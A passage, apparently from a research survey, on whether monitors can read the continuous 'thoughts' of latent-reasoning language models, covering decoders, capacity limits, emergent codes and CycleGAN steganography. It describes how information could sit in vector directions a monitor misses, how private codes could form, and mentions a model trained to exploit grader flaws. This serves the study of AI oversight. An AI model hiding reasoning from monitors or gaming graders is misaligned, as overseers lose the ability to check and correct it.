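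The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, ranks directions by this kind of influence. It finds perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and a strength $\sigma_i$ for each, such that

$$\|W v_i\| = \sigma_i.$$

In the four-token example, the strengths are about 1.41, 1 and 0.01. Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between scores. A direction that raised all 50,000 scores equally would leave the probabilities unchanged, however great its strength.

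Many models divide the hidden state by its root-mean-square size, an operation called RMSNorm, before applying $W$. In the three-token vocabulary, $c$ affects no score directly. With $c = 0$, the normalised thought gives "yes" a probability of 76 percent. With $c = 4$, the division shrinks the other two numbers, and the probability falls to 56 percent. A weakly read direction can thus change how confident the model is without favouring any particular word. A monitor with access to the probabilities could in principle work out the size of $c$ from the lost confidence, but not its sign, because $c = 4$ and $c = -4$ give identical outputs.

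In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found this mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a hidden state from a small number of active features. Some features are "dense", or active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and researchers had suspected that these were artefacts of training. Sun and colleagues measured what share of each feature in a late layer lay along the ten weakest directions of the unembedding matrix. The share was below 0.2 for 99.6 percent of features. Three quarters of the remaining 0.4 percent were dense, and these dense features made up 40 percent of all the dense features in that layer.

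The researchers then removed the component of the hidden state along some of these features and measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is how evenly the probability spreads over the possible next tokens. Removing one feature changed the entropy far more than removing randomly chosen features did. The predictions became more certain, as they do in the example when $c$ is set to zero, and the effect shrank when the researchers held the RMSNorm scaling fixed.

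Ordinary training, even with no monitor to evade, puts information that a model uses into directions that the logit lens barely detects. The lens is also misleading there, because the tokens these features promote are mostly strings that rarely appeared in training. Still, the use that Sun and colleagues identified is modest, and its effect is visible in the output probabilities. Other features in the same weak directions had almost no effect on entropy, and the researchers could only speculate about their purpose. Gemma generates ordinary tokens, so a latent-reasoning model might use such directions differently.

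A decoder can also fail on a direction it reads strongly if the direction's meaning depends on the context. In Gemma's middle layers, Sun and colleagues found pairs of opposed features that seemed to track whichever topics were current. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers pushed the hidden state towards one feature of a pair, the model's continuation often shifted to the topic that the feature had tracked in that text. They then used a language model to classify which feature each continuation matched. For the pairs that responded best, the result was undecided in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the language model was given examples from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts. The features may instead represent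 a general property that is hard to name, but in either case no fixed list of words translates them.

Newer lenses decode intermediate layers better but still have these limits. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which averages matrices of slopes over many positions in text. Their version groups similar hidden states, fits a matrix to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. It shows the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. But it is still one linear map per layer, so if a direction makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, its measured effect can average to zero.

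### How much a thought can hold

A choice among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens carries at most $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits. A continuous thought in the same model has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each take up 12,288 bits of storage, 787 times the token's maximum. *Reflections on Neuralese* makes a similar comparison but predicts that the ratio won't hold in practice.

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, put the comparison in a more useful form. A written chain of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$ and a latent chain of $T$ steps, each with $g$ thoughts of $d$ numbers, can convey at most

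$$I_{\text{text}} \le N \log_2 |V|, \qquad I_{\text{latent}} \le T\,g\,d\,B,$$

where $B$ is the number of bits that each number can carry reliably. Everything depends on $B$, which can be far below 16. If we treat each number as a signal with random noise added, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\text{signal power}}{\text{noise power}}\right).$$

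When signal and noise are equal, $B$ is half a bit and a thought holds 384 bits, about as much as 25 tokens can hold at most. When noise is ten times the signal, a thought holds about 53 bits, or three to four tokens' worth.

Coconut adds no random noise to its thoughts, so the limit on how much usable information a thought can carry comes mainly from the later layers that use it. These layers respond smoothly, so two nearly identical thoughts produce nearly identical results unless the weights applied to them are very large. When a thought holds several pieces of information in overlapping directions, each piece also makes the others harder to read.

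Models may also leave much of the space empty. Wei and colleagues gradually gave a Coconut model more latent steps. Accuracy generally rose up to four steps, then collapsed to 12.5 percent at five. The extra vectors added storage, but the failed model's thoughts held less information. They had become almost identical to one another, and the logit lens decoded them mostly as numbers and rarely as operators such as plus and minus, which the model needs for arithmetic.

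The figure for tokens is an upper limit too, and Chen and colleagues note that grammar and meaning keep real text well below it. Sampling the token from the first section, with probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent, conveys only about 1.2 bits on average. The gap between the two channels may therefore stay wide even after both figures are lowered to realistic values.

The exact size of the gap matters less for monitoring than it seems, because it takes only one bit to record whether the model relied on a hint, or whether it believes someone is testing it. Even the pessimistic estimate of 53 bits leaves room for dozens of such facts.

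### Unread, present and load-bearing

A thought vector can have room for hidden information without containing any. Information is unread if it can change without changing the monitor's report. It is present if someone with full access to the vector could recover it, for instance with a probe. It is load-bearing if removing or altering it changes the answer. In the three-token example, $c$ is always unread. If $c$ has the same value on every problem, it contains no information. If its sign follows the bit $b$, the bit is present, but it becomes load-bearing only when a later step gives $c$ some weight.

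Thought vectors can be hard to read because they do nothing. Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with latent steps on final answers alone. Its thoughts drifted away from the region of the space that written reasoning steps occupy, which would make them harder for any vocabulary-based decoder to interpret. Yet the model did no better than one trained to answer directly, because the training signal from the answer reached mainly the first latent step and the later ones learned very little. The drift alone might have suggested that the model had developed a private language.

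Even in models that work well, thoughts can have little effect on the answer. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, varied the number of latent steps after training, down to zero. On ProsQA, the logic task from the first section, three of the four methods scored almost the same with no latent steps as with the usual number. On GSM8k the steps mattered more, but a CODI model built on Llama still solved around 30 percent of the problems without them.

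The researchers also added random noise to the latent embedding just before the model wrote its answer. Numbers in a GPT-2 thought typically have a magnitude of about 0.9, and the noise had a standard deviation of 100, enough to destroy practically all of the thought. A Llama-based Coconut model still answered around 20 percent of GSM8k problems correctly, compared with 34 percent without the noise. When Cui and colleagues did the same to the last token before the answer in a written chain of thought, accuracy fell almost to zero.

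These models had found shortcuts from the question to the answer. This weakens the case for hidden reasoning in them, because a thought that the model can do without contains no important hidden information. It also limits what a decoder can offer, since even a perfect translation of an unused thought would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer.

### Replacing a thought with its translation

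Noise destroys the readable and unread parts of a thought together. To find out whether the unread part matters, an experimenter has to keep what the monitor reads and discard the rest:

1. Run the model on a problem and record a thought $h$.
2. Decode $h$ into text.
3. Build a new thought $\hat h$ from that text alone, using a second network or the average of many thoughts that decode to the same text.
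4. Put $\hat h$ in place of $h$, let the model continue, and compare the answers.

In the three-token example, suppose $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ to match the bit $b$, and a later step predicts $b$ with log-odds of $3c$. The model then gives the true value of $b$ a probability of 95 percent. The monitor decodes the thought as "yes". Replacing the thought with the average thought that decodes to "yes", $(2,\ 0.5,\ 0)$, sets $c$ to 0 and lowers the probability to 50 percent. This drop shows that the original thought carried information about $b$ that the word "yes" does not include.

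Either result needs a control. An unchanged answer could mean that the text was sufficient or that the model didn't use the thought, as on ProsQA. Inserting a thought from a different problem distinguishes the two, because the answer should change if the thought matters. A changed answer could mean that the discarded part carried information, or only that the model handles $\hat h$ badly because it is an unusual vector. To distinguish these, the experimenter can write $h = \hat h + r$ and swap the remainders $r$ between two problems whose thoughts decode to the same text. If the answers swap too, the remainders contain information that the model uses and the decoder missed.

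Work on sparse autoencoders shows that imperfect reconstruction is a serious problem. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, written when these tools were at an earlier stage, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a language model's hidden states at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstructions usually degraded next-token prediction to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He also argued that the usual way of reporting the loss made this damage look small. The reconstructions had left out something the model used, or had introduced errors it could not tolerate, and the replacement test alone cannot show which.

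### Training thoughts to match written steps

Instead of searching for a decoder afterwards, developers can train the thoughts to be decodable. In SIM-CoT, the step decoder is a second language model that receives only the $k$-th thought, $z_k$, and has to write out the $k$-th step of a worked solution, $s_k$. The total loss combines its errors with the errors in the final answer $a$ to the question $x$:

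$$L = -\lambda_{\text{step}} \sum_k \log p_\phi(s_k \mid z_k)\; -\; \lambda_{\text{ans}} \log p_\theta(a \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_K).$$

Gradients from the step loss pass through the decoder into the thoughts and then into the main model. After training, developers can remove the decoder to save computation or keep it as a monitor.

The method improves accuracy as well as readability. On GSM8k it produced these scores, in percent:

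| Model | Latent method | Without step decoder | With step decoder | Reasoning in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

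It also prevented the collapse that Wei and colleagues had seen in Coconut, and training remained stable with 8 or 16 thoughts. Chen and colleagues trained one shared decoder to recover written steps from the frozen thoughts of several models, and found that models reasoned more accurately when the decoder could recover more of their steps. In these experiments, developers did not have to give up performance to get readable thoughts.

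But a successful decoder proves only that the text is in the vector. Let $Z$ be the thought, $S$ the written step and $B$ anything else the thought might contain. The information in the thought about both splits into two parts:

$$I(Z; S, B) = I(Z; S) + I(Z; B \mid S).$$

A low step loss means $I(Z;S)$ is high, but it does not limit $I(Z; B \mid S)$, the information about $B$ that the thought holds once the step is known. In the three-token example, a decoder that outputs "yes" for $(2,\ 0.5,\ c)$ is always right, whatever the value of $c$.

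Training may even preserve such a gap. As long as $c$ is unrelated to the wording of the step, the decoder predicts best by ignoring it. The step loss then has no slope along $c$, but the answer loss may have one, so gradient descent can store information there without making the decoder less accurate. How much this lowers the loss depends on the task. In school arithmetic, the written steps already contain everything needed for the answer, so extra information in $c$ would hardly help. It could help more when the written solution omits something useful, such as a hint that gives the answer away.

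The decoder can also make the opposite error and supply content that the thought lacks. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) compares a separate decoder of the SIM-CoT type with supervision through the model's own output layer, which writes the answer. The paper points out that with a separate decoder, the supervision no longer passes directly through that layer, and the decoder trains under "teacher forcing", meaning that it predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens in view. A decoder that has just seen "3 × 400 =" can work out 1200 by itself, so a low loss on that token is weak evidence that the thought contained the number.

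### Building thoughts from token embeddings

A stricter design builds the thought out of tokens in the first place. Each thought is a weighted average of token embeddings $e_i$:

$$h = \sum_i p_i e_i, \qquad p_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

The vectors in *Latent-GRPO*, from the previous section, are of this type. Suppose the three rows of the example also serve as embeddings. Weights of 0.7 for "yes", 0.1 for "no" and 0.2 for "maybe" then give the thought $(0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0)$. The third number is zero for any choice of weights, so the thought can't carry information in this hidden direction. A monitor that sees all the weights can compute the thought exactly.

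The weights can still carry a message. Changing them to 0.69, 0.11 and 0.2 produces a slightly different thought, but a monitor that reports "mostly yes" would give the same report for both. In a real vocabulary, small weights on thousands of obscure tokens could together move the average in almost any direction, and a monitor that lists only the top few tokens would miss most of this. Developers can prevent this by keeping only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step. Ten tokens leave nine free numbers, compared with 768 for an unrestricted GPT-2 thought. With $k = 1$, the model writes ordinary tokens, and only the choice of token can carry information. Any larger $k$ still leaves less room for hidden information than an unrestricted thought, but the weights vary smoothly, so gradients can pass through them and train them directly.

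Other methods leave the thought unrestricted but add a penalty for differing from a target derived from text. CoLaR, for example, trains each thought towards the average representation of several consecutive tokens. Of the four methods that Cui and colleagues tested, CoLaR depended most on its thoughts. Without latent steps, its accuracy fell almost to zero on GSM8k and to about 50 percent on ProsQA, the same as guessing. Close supervision appears to make a model rely more on its thoughts, but Cui and colleagues found that it also makes the thoughts worse at keeping several possible next steps open.

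A penalty shrinks a hidden signal without eliminating it. If storing a signal of size $c$ lowers the answer loss by $gc$ for small $c$ and the penalty is $\lambda c^2$, training settles at $c = g/(2\lambda)$. A tenfold increase in the penalty makes the signal ten times smaller, and a later layer can compensate with larger weights.

Chen and colleagues also compared training thoughts to match a fixed encoding of each written step with training them so that a decoder could recover the step. Matching the encoding tended to collapse the space of thoughts and reduce the information they held. Requiring only that the text be recoverable preserved more information, because the thought could take any form from which the decoder could still write the step. This gives developers a reason to prefer recoverable text, but the freedom that helps the model reason also leaves parts of the vector that the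 decoder doesn't read.

### Natural language autoencoders

The decoders described so far produce single tokens or the steps of a known solution. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general decoder developed at Anthropic. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of up to a few hundred tokens. Another copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector $\hat h$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbaliser has to learn by reinforcement learning because its output is sampled text.

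The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance that the reconstruction explains:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. After an initial stage in which the verbaliser learned to summarise the preceding text, scores were around 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. The researchers first rescaled every hidden state to the same length, so the score does not count anything that the length conveys.

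The descriptions therefore miss between a fifth and two fifths of the variance, but variance is a poor guide to importance. In a vector of GPT-2's size with its variance spread evenly, a fifth would correspond to about 154 of the 768 directions, and storing one bit takes only one. A description that scored 0.99 would still leave room for several hidden bits, while one that scored 0.6 might omit nothing the model uses.

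The system can rebuild vectors from text, which the replacement test requires. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it for a related experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the description of the model's hidden state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt vectors from both versions. They added a multiple of the difference to the original hidden state, and the model changed its rhyme to match in about half of the attempts. This shows that the description captured something that influences the output. The experiment left the rest of the hidden state in place, so it did not test whether the description was complete.

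A hidden code could also develop inside the description. The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, and the reconstruction score does not require them to use words in their normal sense. To check for a code, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes lowered the scores only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. But some early runs without the initial summarising stage drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimisation would probably produce a code. Anyone who runs a replacement test with such a system should therefore paraphrase the description before rebuilding the thought.

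The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

The information a translator recovers also depends on the layer it was trained on. In one test, the researchers examined a Claude model that others had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the systems that grade AI answers. This motive appeared in the output of a translator trained on a layer just before the middle of the model. The output of translators trained on a layer two thirds of the way through included particular flaws that the model exploited, but not the overall motive. So even when a translation from one layer shows nothing of concern, another layer may hold relevant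 information.

Anthropic nevertheless used these translators when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, mostly to generate hypotheses that the researchers then checked by other methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that improving, evaluating and deploying methods that inspect a model's internal activations is becoming more urgent. The concern is that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read only outputs and written reasoning would catch fewer problems. The Claude models in these experiments write tokens, so an auditor can compare a description with the surrounding text. A chain of continuous thoughts has no such text for its intermediate steps, so an auditor would have fewer ways to notice a mistranslation.

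## Experiments with small networks that learn to pass messages

Experiments can test whether training puts information where a monitor cannot read it. The most direct comparisons of the two training signals date from 2016 and 2017, well before latent-reasoning models existed. In most of them, small networks called agents had to invent a code to succeed at a shared task.

### Prisoners, digits and one-bit messages

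Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in two ways. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a message is an action like any other. Each agent learns by trial to estimate the reward that will follow each possible message, and usually sends the one with the highest estimate. Like the policy gradient, this method, called Q-learning, learns about a message only from the rewards that follow it. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the agents exchange real numbers during training, and gradients pass from the receiver's errors back into the sender. After training, the software replaces each number with 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so both kinds of agent then send single bits.

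One task came from a riddle in which a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner each day to a room with a light switch, the prisoners' only means of communication. A prisoner in the room may announce that everyone has visited, and the group gains a point if this is true and loses one if it is false. With three prisoners, both RIAL and DIAL found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL found it substantially faster when the agents shared one set of weights. The switch's position showed whether one or two prisoners had visited so far. With four prisoners and ten days, each agent has $4^{88{,}572}$ possible policies. DIAL with shared weights again did best, while RIAL without shared weights did no better than agents that could not communicate.

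Two other tasks used images of handwritten digits. In the first, each of two agents saw a red or green digit and could send one bit, giving either the colour or whether the digit was odd. Sending whether it was odd earned more reward. RIAL fluctuated around poor solutions, and DIAL scored far higher. In the second task, each agent had to name the other's digit after five steps, sending one bit per step. The last message arrived too late to use, which left four bits, the fewest that can distinguish ten digits. RIAL failed to learn this task. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits and performed optimally, although the only reward came at the end.

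Foerster and colleagues use a simpler game to explain RIAL's difficulty. The sender sees a bit $s_1$, and the receiver sees a bit $s_2$ and chooses an action $a$, which is 0 or 1. The reward is $+1$ if $s_1 + s_2 + a$ is even and $-1$ if it is odd. Until the receiver uses the message, the average reward is zero whichever message the sender sends, so the sender has no reason to prefer one to another.

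DIAL's gradient multiplies each of the receiver's errors by the slope of its prediction with respect to the message. Suppose $s_1 = 0$ and the receiver predicts rewards close to zero. Its errors, prediction minus reward, are about $-1$ when $s_2 + a$ is even and $+1$ when it is odd, so they cancel out. But if the starting weights happen to make the slope $+0.1$ in the even cases and $-0.1$ in the odd ones, every product is about $-0.1$ and every case pushes the message up. If $s_1 = 1$, the rewards are reversed and every case pushes the message down. The message therefore depends on $s_1$ from the first update. RIAL can also benefit once the receiver's actions respond to the message, but it has to detect that small effect among rewards of $+1$ and $-1$.

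### How noise made the messages discrete

During training, DIAL adds random noise to each message and passes the result through the logistic function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Foerster and colleagues found noise with a standard deviation of 2 essential for good performance in most of their experiments. Noise within one standard deviation can turn a message of 0 into anything from about 0.12 to 0.88, but it leaves a message of 10 above 0.999 because the logistic function is nearly flat there. Only messages far from 0 in either direction get through reliably, so training pushes the sender towards large positive or negative numbers. In the switch riddle, messages clustered in the middle of the range without noise and split into two groups with it.

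With too little noise, the agents learned to send more than one bit in a single number when the task rewarded it. Foerster and colleagues shortened the digit-naming task to two steps, which left one usable bit for ten digits. At a noise level of 0.5, converting the messages to real bits reduced the score to about 0.7 times the training score, because the agents relied on fine differences that the conversion erased. With five steps and four usable bits, this drop disappeared. Gradient training used capacity the designers had not intended, but mainly where the intended capacity was too small for the task. Enough noise prevented this even where sending extra information would have raised the training reward. Noise in a continuous thought should similarly limit what training can hide there, though it would also limit what the model can use the thought for.

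*An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (2023) tested a version of DIAL that converts messages to bits even during training and ignores the conversion only when computing gradients. Only this version consistently ranked among the best methods. Agents can therefore learn from gradients without the extra capacity of real-valued messages.

### Cars at a junction

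Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, compared sampled symbols with continuous vectors in a traffic simulation. Up to ten cars crossed a junction, each controlled by an agent that could see only the neighbouring cells, and a run failed if any cars collided. The agents broadcast either symbols, which they learned to use by policy gradient, or vectors. The agents learned when to drive and brake by policy gradient in both cases, but with vectors the gradient of each driving decision also passed back through the messages, as in Jung's method for training Coconut. The failure rates, in percent, were:

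| Task and network | No communication | Symbols | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard junction, feedforward | 20.6 | 15.8 | 2.2 |
| Standard junction, simple recurrent | 19.5 | 15.2 | 7.6 |
| Standard junction, recurrent with gated memory | 9.4 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Easy junction, feedforward | 15.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Four connected junctions, simple recurrent | 26.9 | 28.2 | 22.5 |

On the easy junction, agents trained by trial and reward learned a symbolic code that worked almost as well as vectors. On the four connected junctions, symbols did not help, and the advantage of vectors was about as large as the variation between runs. The comparison also does not separate the effect of easier training from that of capacity, since a vector of 50 numbers can carry more information than one symbol. But the agents left much of that capacity unused. Most of the vectors they broadcast were close to zero,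 even though their hidden states varied widely.

### Describing photographs in invented words

*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) came closer to isolating the training signal. In its referential game, a sender sees a photograph and describes it in up to 14 tokens from an invented vocabulary of 10,000. A receiver must pick that photograph out of 128. Havrylov and Titov trained the sender either with REINFORCE, a standard form of the score-function gradient, or with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, a differentiable approximation to sampling.

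The approximation adds a random number $g_k$ to each token's log-probability and applies a softmax with a temperature $\tau$:

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{\exp((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau)}.$$

If the random numbers $g_k$ come from a Gumbel distribution, the token with the largest $\tilde w_k$ is an exact sample from the original probabilities. In the first section's example, the tokens "60", "50" and "so" had probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. If their random numbers are 0.2, 0.9 and $-0.3$ and the temperature is 1, the weights are about 55, 40 and 5 percent. The sender transmits the ordinary token "60", but the training software computes gradients as if it had transmitted the mixture. The resulting gradient estimate is biased, but after 400 updates it almost always pointed within 90 degrees of the true gradient, which is close enough to improve the sender.

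Havrylov and Titov gave REINFORCE a baseline and tuned its learning rate, but it usually needed five times as many updates to converge as the approximation did, and its codes were less successful. REINFORCE did better only when messages were a single token long. The researchers suggest that an unbiased estimate mattered more than a precise one in this easier setting. Longer messages made training faster with the approximation but had no clear effect on REINFORCE's speed.

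Both methods transmitted ordinary tokens, so a larger channel does not explain the fivefold difference. This difference is much smaller than the hundredfold one in the one-bit example, but each update here already averaged over 128 photographs. The result also shows that gradients can help build a code in words if developers approximate the sampling step this way. When Havrylov and Titov instead transmitted the mixtures during training and switched to real tokens for testing, the success rate dropped by up to 20 percent.

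Later work on invented languages has largely accepted this ranking. *VQEL* (2025) describes REINFORCE as unstable and the Gumbel approach as often better, and *CtD* (2026) leaves reinforcement learning out of its comparisons, citing Havrylov and Titov. Gumbel noise has since been used in language-model reasoning too. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses it to vary thoughts made of token mixtures, but treats the noise as the action and makes the sampled noise more likely when the attempt scores well, so the model still learns about each thought through the reward.

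### A map that stores a photograph

The agents in these games had no reason to disguise their messages, so the results concern how easily a code develops, not whether it stays hidden. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes an experiment with images that did involve hiding. One network, $F$, turned aerial photographs into street maps, and another, $G$, turned maps into photographs. They were trained on about 1,000 images of each kind, with two main requirements. The generated images had to fool discriminators, which are networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones. Converting an image to the other kind and back also had to return the original, with a loss for photographs of $\|G(F(x)) - x\|$.

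The round trip reproduced details that weren't visible in the map. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, but $G$ restored the dots. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, they found a fine pattern in parts that had looked blank. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 spoiled the reconstruction, and so did ordinary JPEG compression. Smooth noise, which varies gradually across the image, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint pattern rather than the visible map.

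Many different photographs correspond to the same map, because maps do not show roof colours or individual trees. If $F$ drew only a normal map, it would lose these details and the round-trip loss would rise, but if it drew them visibly, the discriminator would classify the map as generated. However, $G$ responds to tiny changes in its input, and gradients through $G$ show how each pixel of the map should change to improve the reconstruction. A faint pattern therefore lowers the round-trip loss without making the map look wrong, so training can produce one even though hiding information is not an objective. Training also made $G$ more sensitive, so that smaller changes to its input were enough to make it produce a chosen photograph.

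SIM-CoT's two losses leave similar room for extra information in a thought, and the CycleGAN result shows that gradient descent can use it. But the pressure to store extra information was much stronger in CycleGAN, because the round-trip loss rewards every recoverable detail of the photograph, whereas an answer loss rewards only details that improve the answer. Chu and colleagues did not train a version by trial and reward, so their experiment does not show how much harder the pattern would have been to find that way.

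*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, where the system could openly store the extra details it needs to reconstruct the aerial photograph. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) added faint random noise during training to disturb the hidden message, much as DIAL's noise removes fine differences between messages.

### What a pretrained language model changes

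The agents in these games depended on communication and had no existing language to use. A language model can often write a useful fact down openly, so it has less to gain from a private code. A code could be easier for it to develop because it writes and reads with the same weights, and sharing weights helped both RIAL and DIAL. But a long chain of thought could make developing one harder, because the reward is a noisier guide to each word than it is in a short message.

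Havrylov and Titov tried to make the messages resemble natural language by penalising those to which a language model trained on human captions assigned low probability. The success rate was 52.51 percent with the penalty and 95.65 percent without it. A receiver trained on real captions also scored 52.51 percent, so the code learned without the penalty suited the game much better than ordinary descriptions did. The penalty preserved only the statistics of the language, so, as the researchers point out, "red" could still come to mean blue.

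Pretraining teaches a model the usual meanings of words, but later training can weaken them. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning on final answers puts no pressure on the chain of thought to remain natural language. It gives the example of a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on GSM8k, which changed both its style and what some of its terms referred to. A monitor that assumed the usual meanings of those terms could misread the reasoning, even if the model gained nothing from the change.

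Natural language autoencoders resemble a referential game between pretrained networks, with the verbaliser as sender and the reconstructor as receiver. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that their reconstruction score cannot reveal a private code. If the verbaliser consistently swaps the meanings of words and the reconstructor swaps them back, the score stays the same. To look for such codes, Denamganaï tested a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser. For a Qwen model, it performed as well as the original reconstructor. For a Gemma model, the original did better on some tests, which suggests that the pair had developed a partly private code.

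The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder whose training started with deliberately false descriptions. It explained 68 percent of the variance, close to the 70 percent for a normal autoencoder, even though 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. The false claims came from the supervised start, and a few correct details, such as the last word of the text, may have been enough for the reconstruction. The reward did not keep the normal autoencoder accurate either, as its share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during reinforcement learning.

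Vectors have a weaker connection to human language than words do, because ordinary pretraining never uses a hidden state as an input embedding. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave hidden states from a middle-to-late layer to an untrained verbaliser, it wrote nonsense. Similarly, *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) passes final hidden states between language-model agents through an adapter that must learn to rescale and interpret them. In this respect, continuous thoughts resemble DIAL's messages more than written reasoning does. But they start with some connection to language, because pretraining has already shaped the final hidden state to predict words.

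## Experiments that read the thoughts of latent-reasoning models

Coconut and CODI models have a further connection to language because both learn from written solutions. Researchers can therefore check whether gradient training has kept the models' thoughts readable or has put information that the answer depends on where a decoder misses it. Most studies test either what a decoder can read in the thoughts or whether the thoughts affect the answer, but not both. Several also raise doubts about whether the models use their thoughts at all.

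### Answers without thoughts

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each with six thoughts per problem. They then stopped the thinking after zero to five thoughts and checked whether the answer changed. On ProsQA and on PrOntoQA, a similar logic test, the models rarely needed any thoughts to reach their usual answer, while models that reasoned in words needed between 47 and 98 percent of their written reasoning. On GSM8k, the latent-reasoning models did need some of their thoughts, though a smaller share than the models that reasoned in words needed of their text.

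The ProsQA result is surprising because Coconut had beaten written reasoning there by almost 20 points, which Hao and colleagues attributed to a search within the continuous thoughts. To test that explanation, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer directly, after written reasoning or after continuous thoughts, so all three modes shared the same training data. On both logic tests, Coconut scored the same with continuous thoughts as with direct answers, and CODI's two scores differed by at most 0.4 points. Most of Coconut's advantage seems to have come from its training rather than from the thoughts it produced when answering.

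Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, also removed the thoughts from GPT-2 models, and they added two comparison models. One followed Coconut's curriculum but used learned "pause" tokens, which are the same on every problem, in place of the fed-back vectors. The other was a Coconut model whose training mixed in examples from other stages of the curriculum 30 percent of the time. The accuracies, in percent, were:

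| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | ProsQA, without | GSM8k, with thoughts | GSM8k, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

In arithmetic, the standard Coconut model lost more than three quarters of its accuracy. The model trained on a mixed curriculum did better without its thoughts, coming close to the 41.9 percent accuracy of a GPT-2 model that reasons in words. Perhaps the mixed training had left it able to write out its reasoning when it had no thoughts to use.

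A model whose thoughts are removed may reach the answer another way, so removing them cannot show whether the model uses them when it has them. Aswal and colleagues therefore ran each model on two problems with different answers and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts did not restore any of the first problem's output. In arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together restored much of the first problem's output in Coconut and CODI, even though the model was still reading the second question. So, at least in arithmetic, the thoughts of these small models contain problem-specific information that the models use to produce their answers.

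### Swapping thoughts between problems

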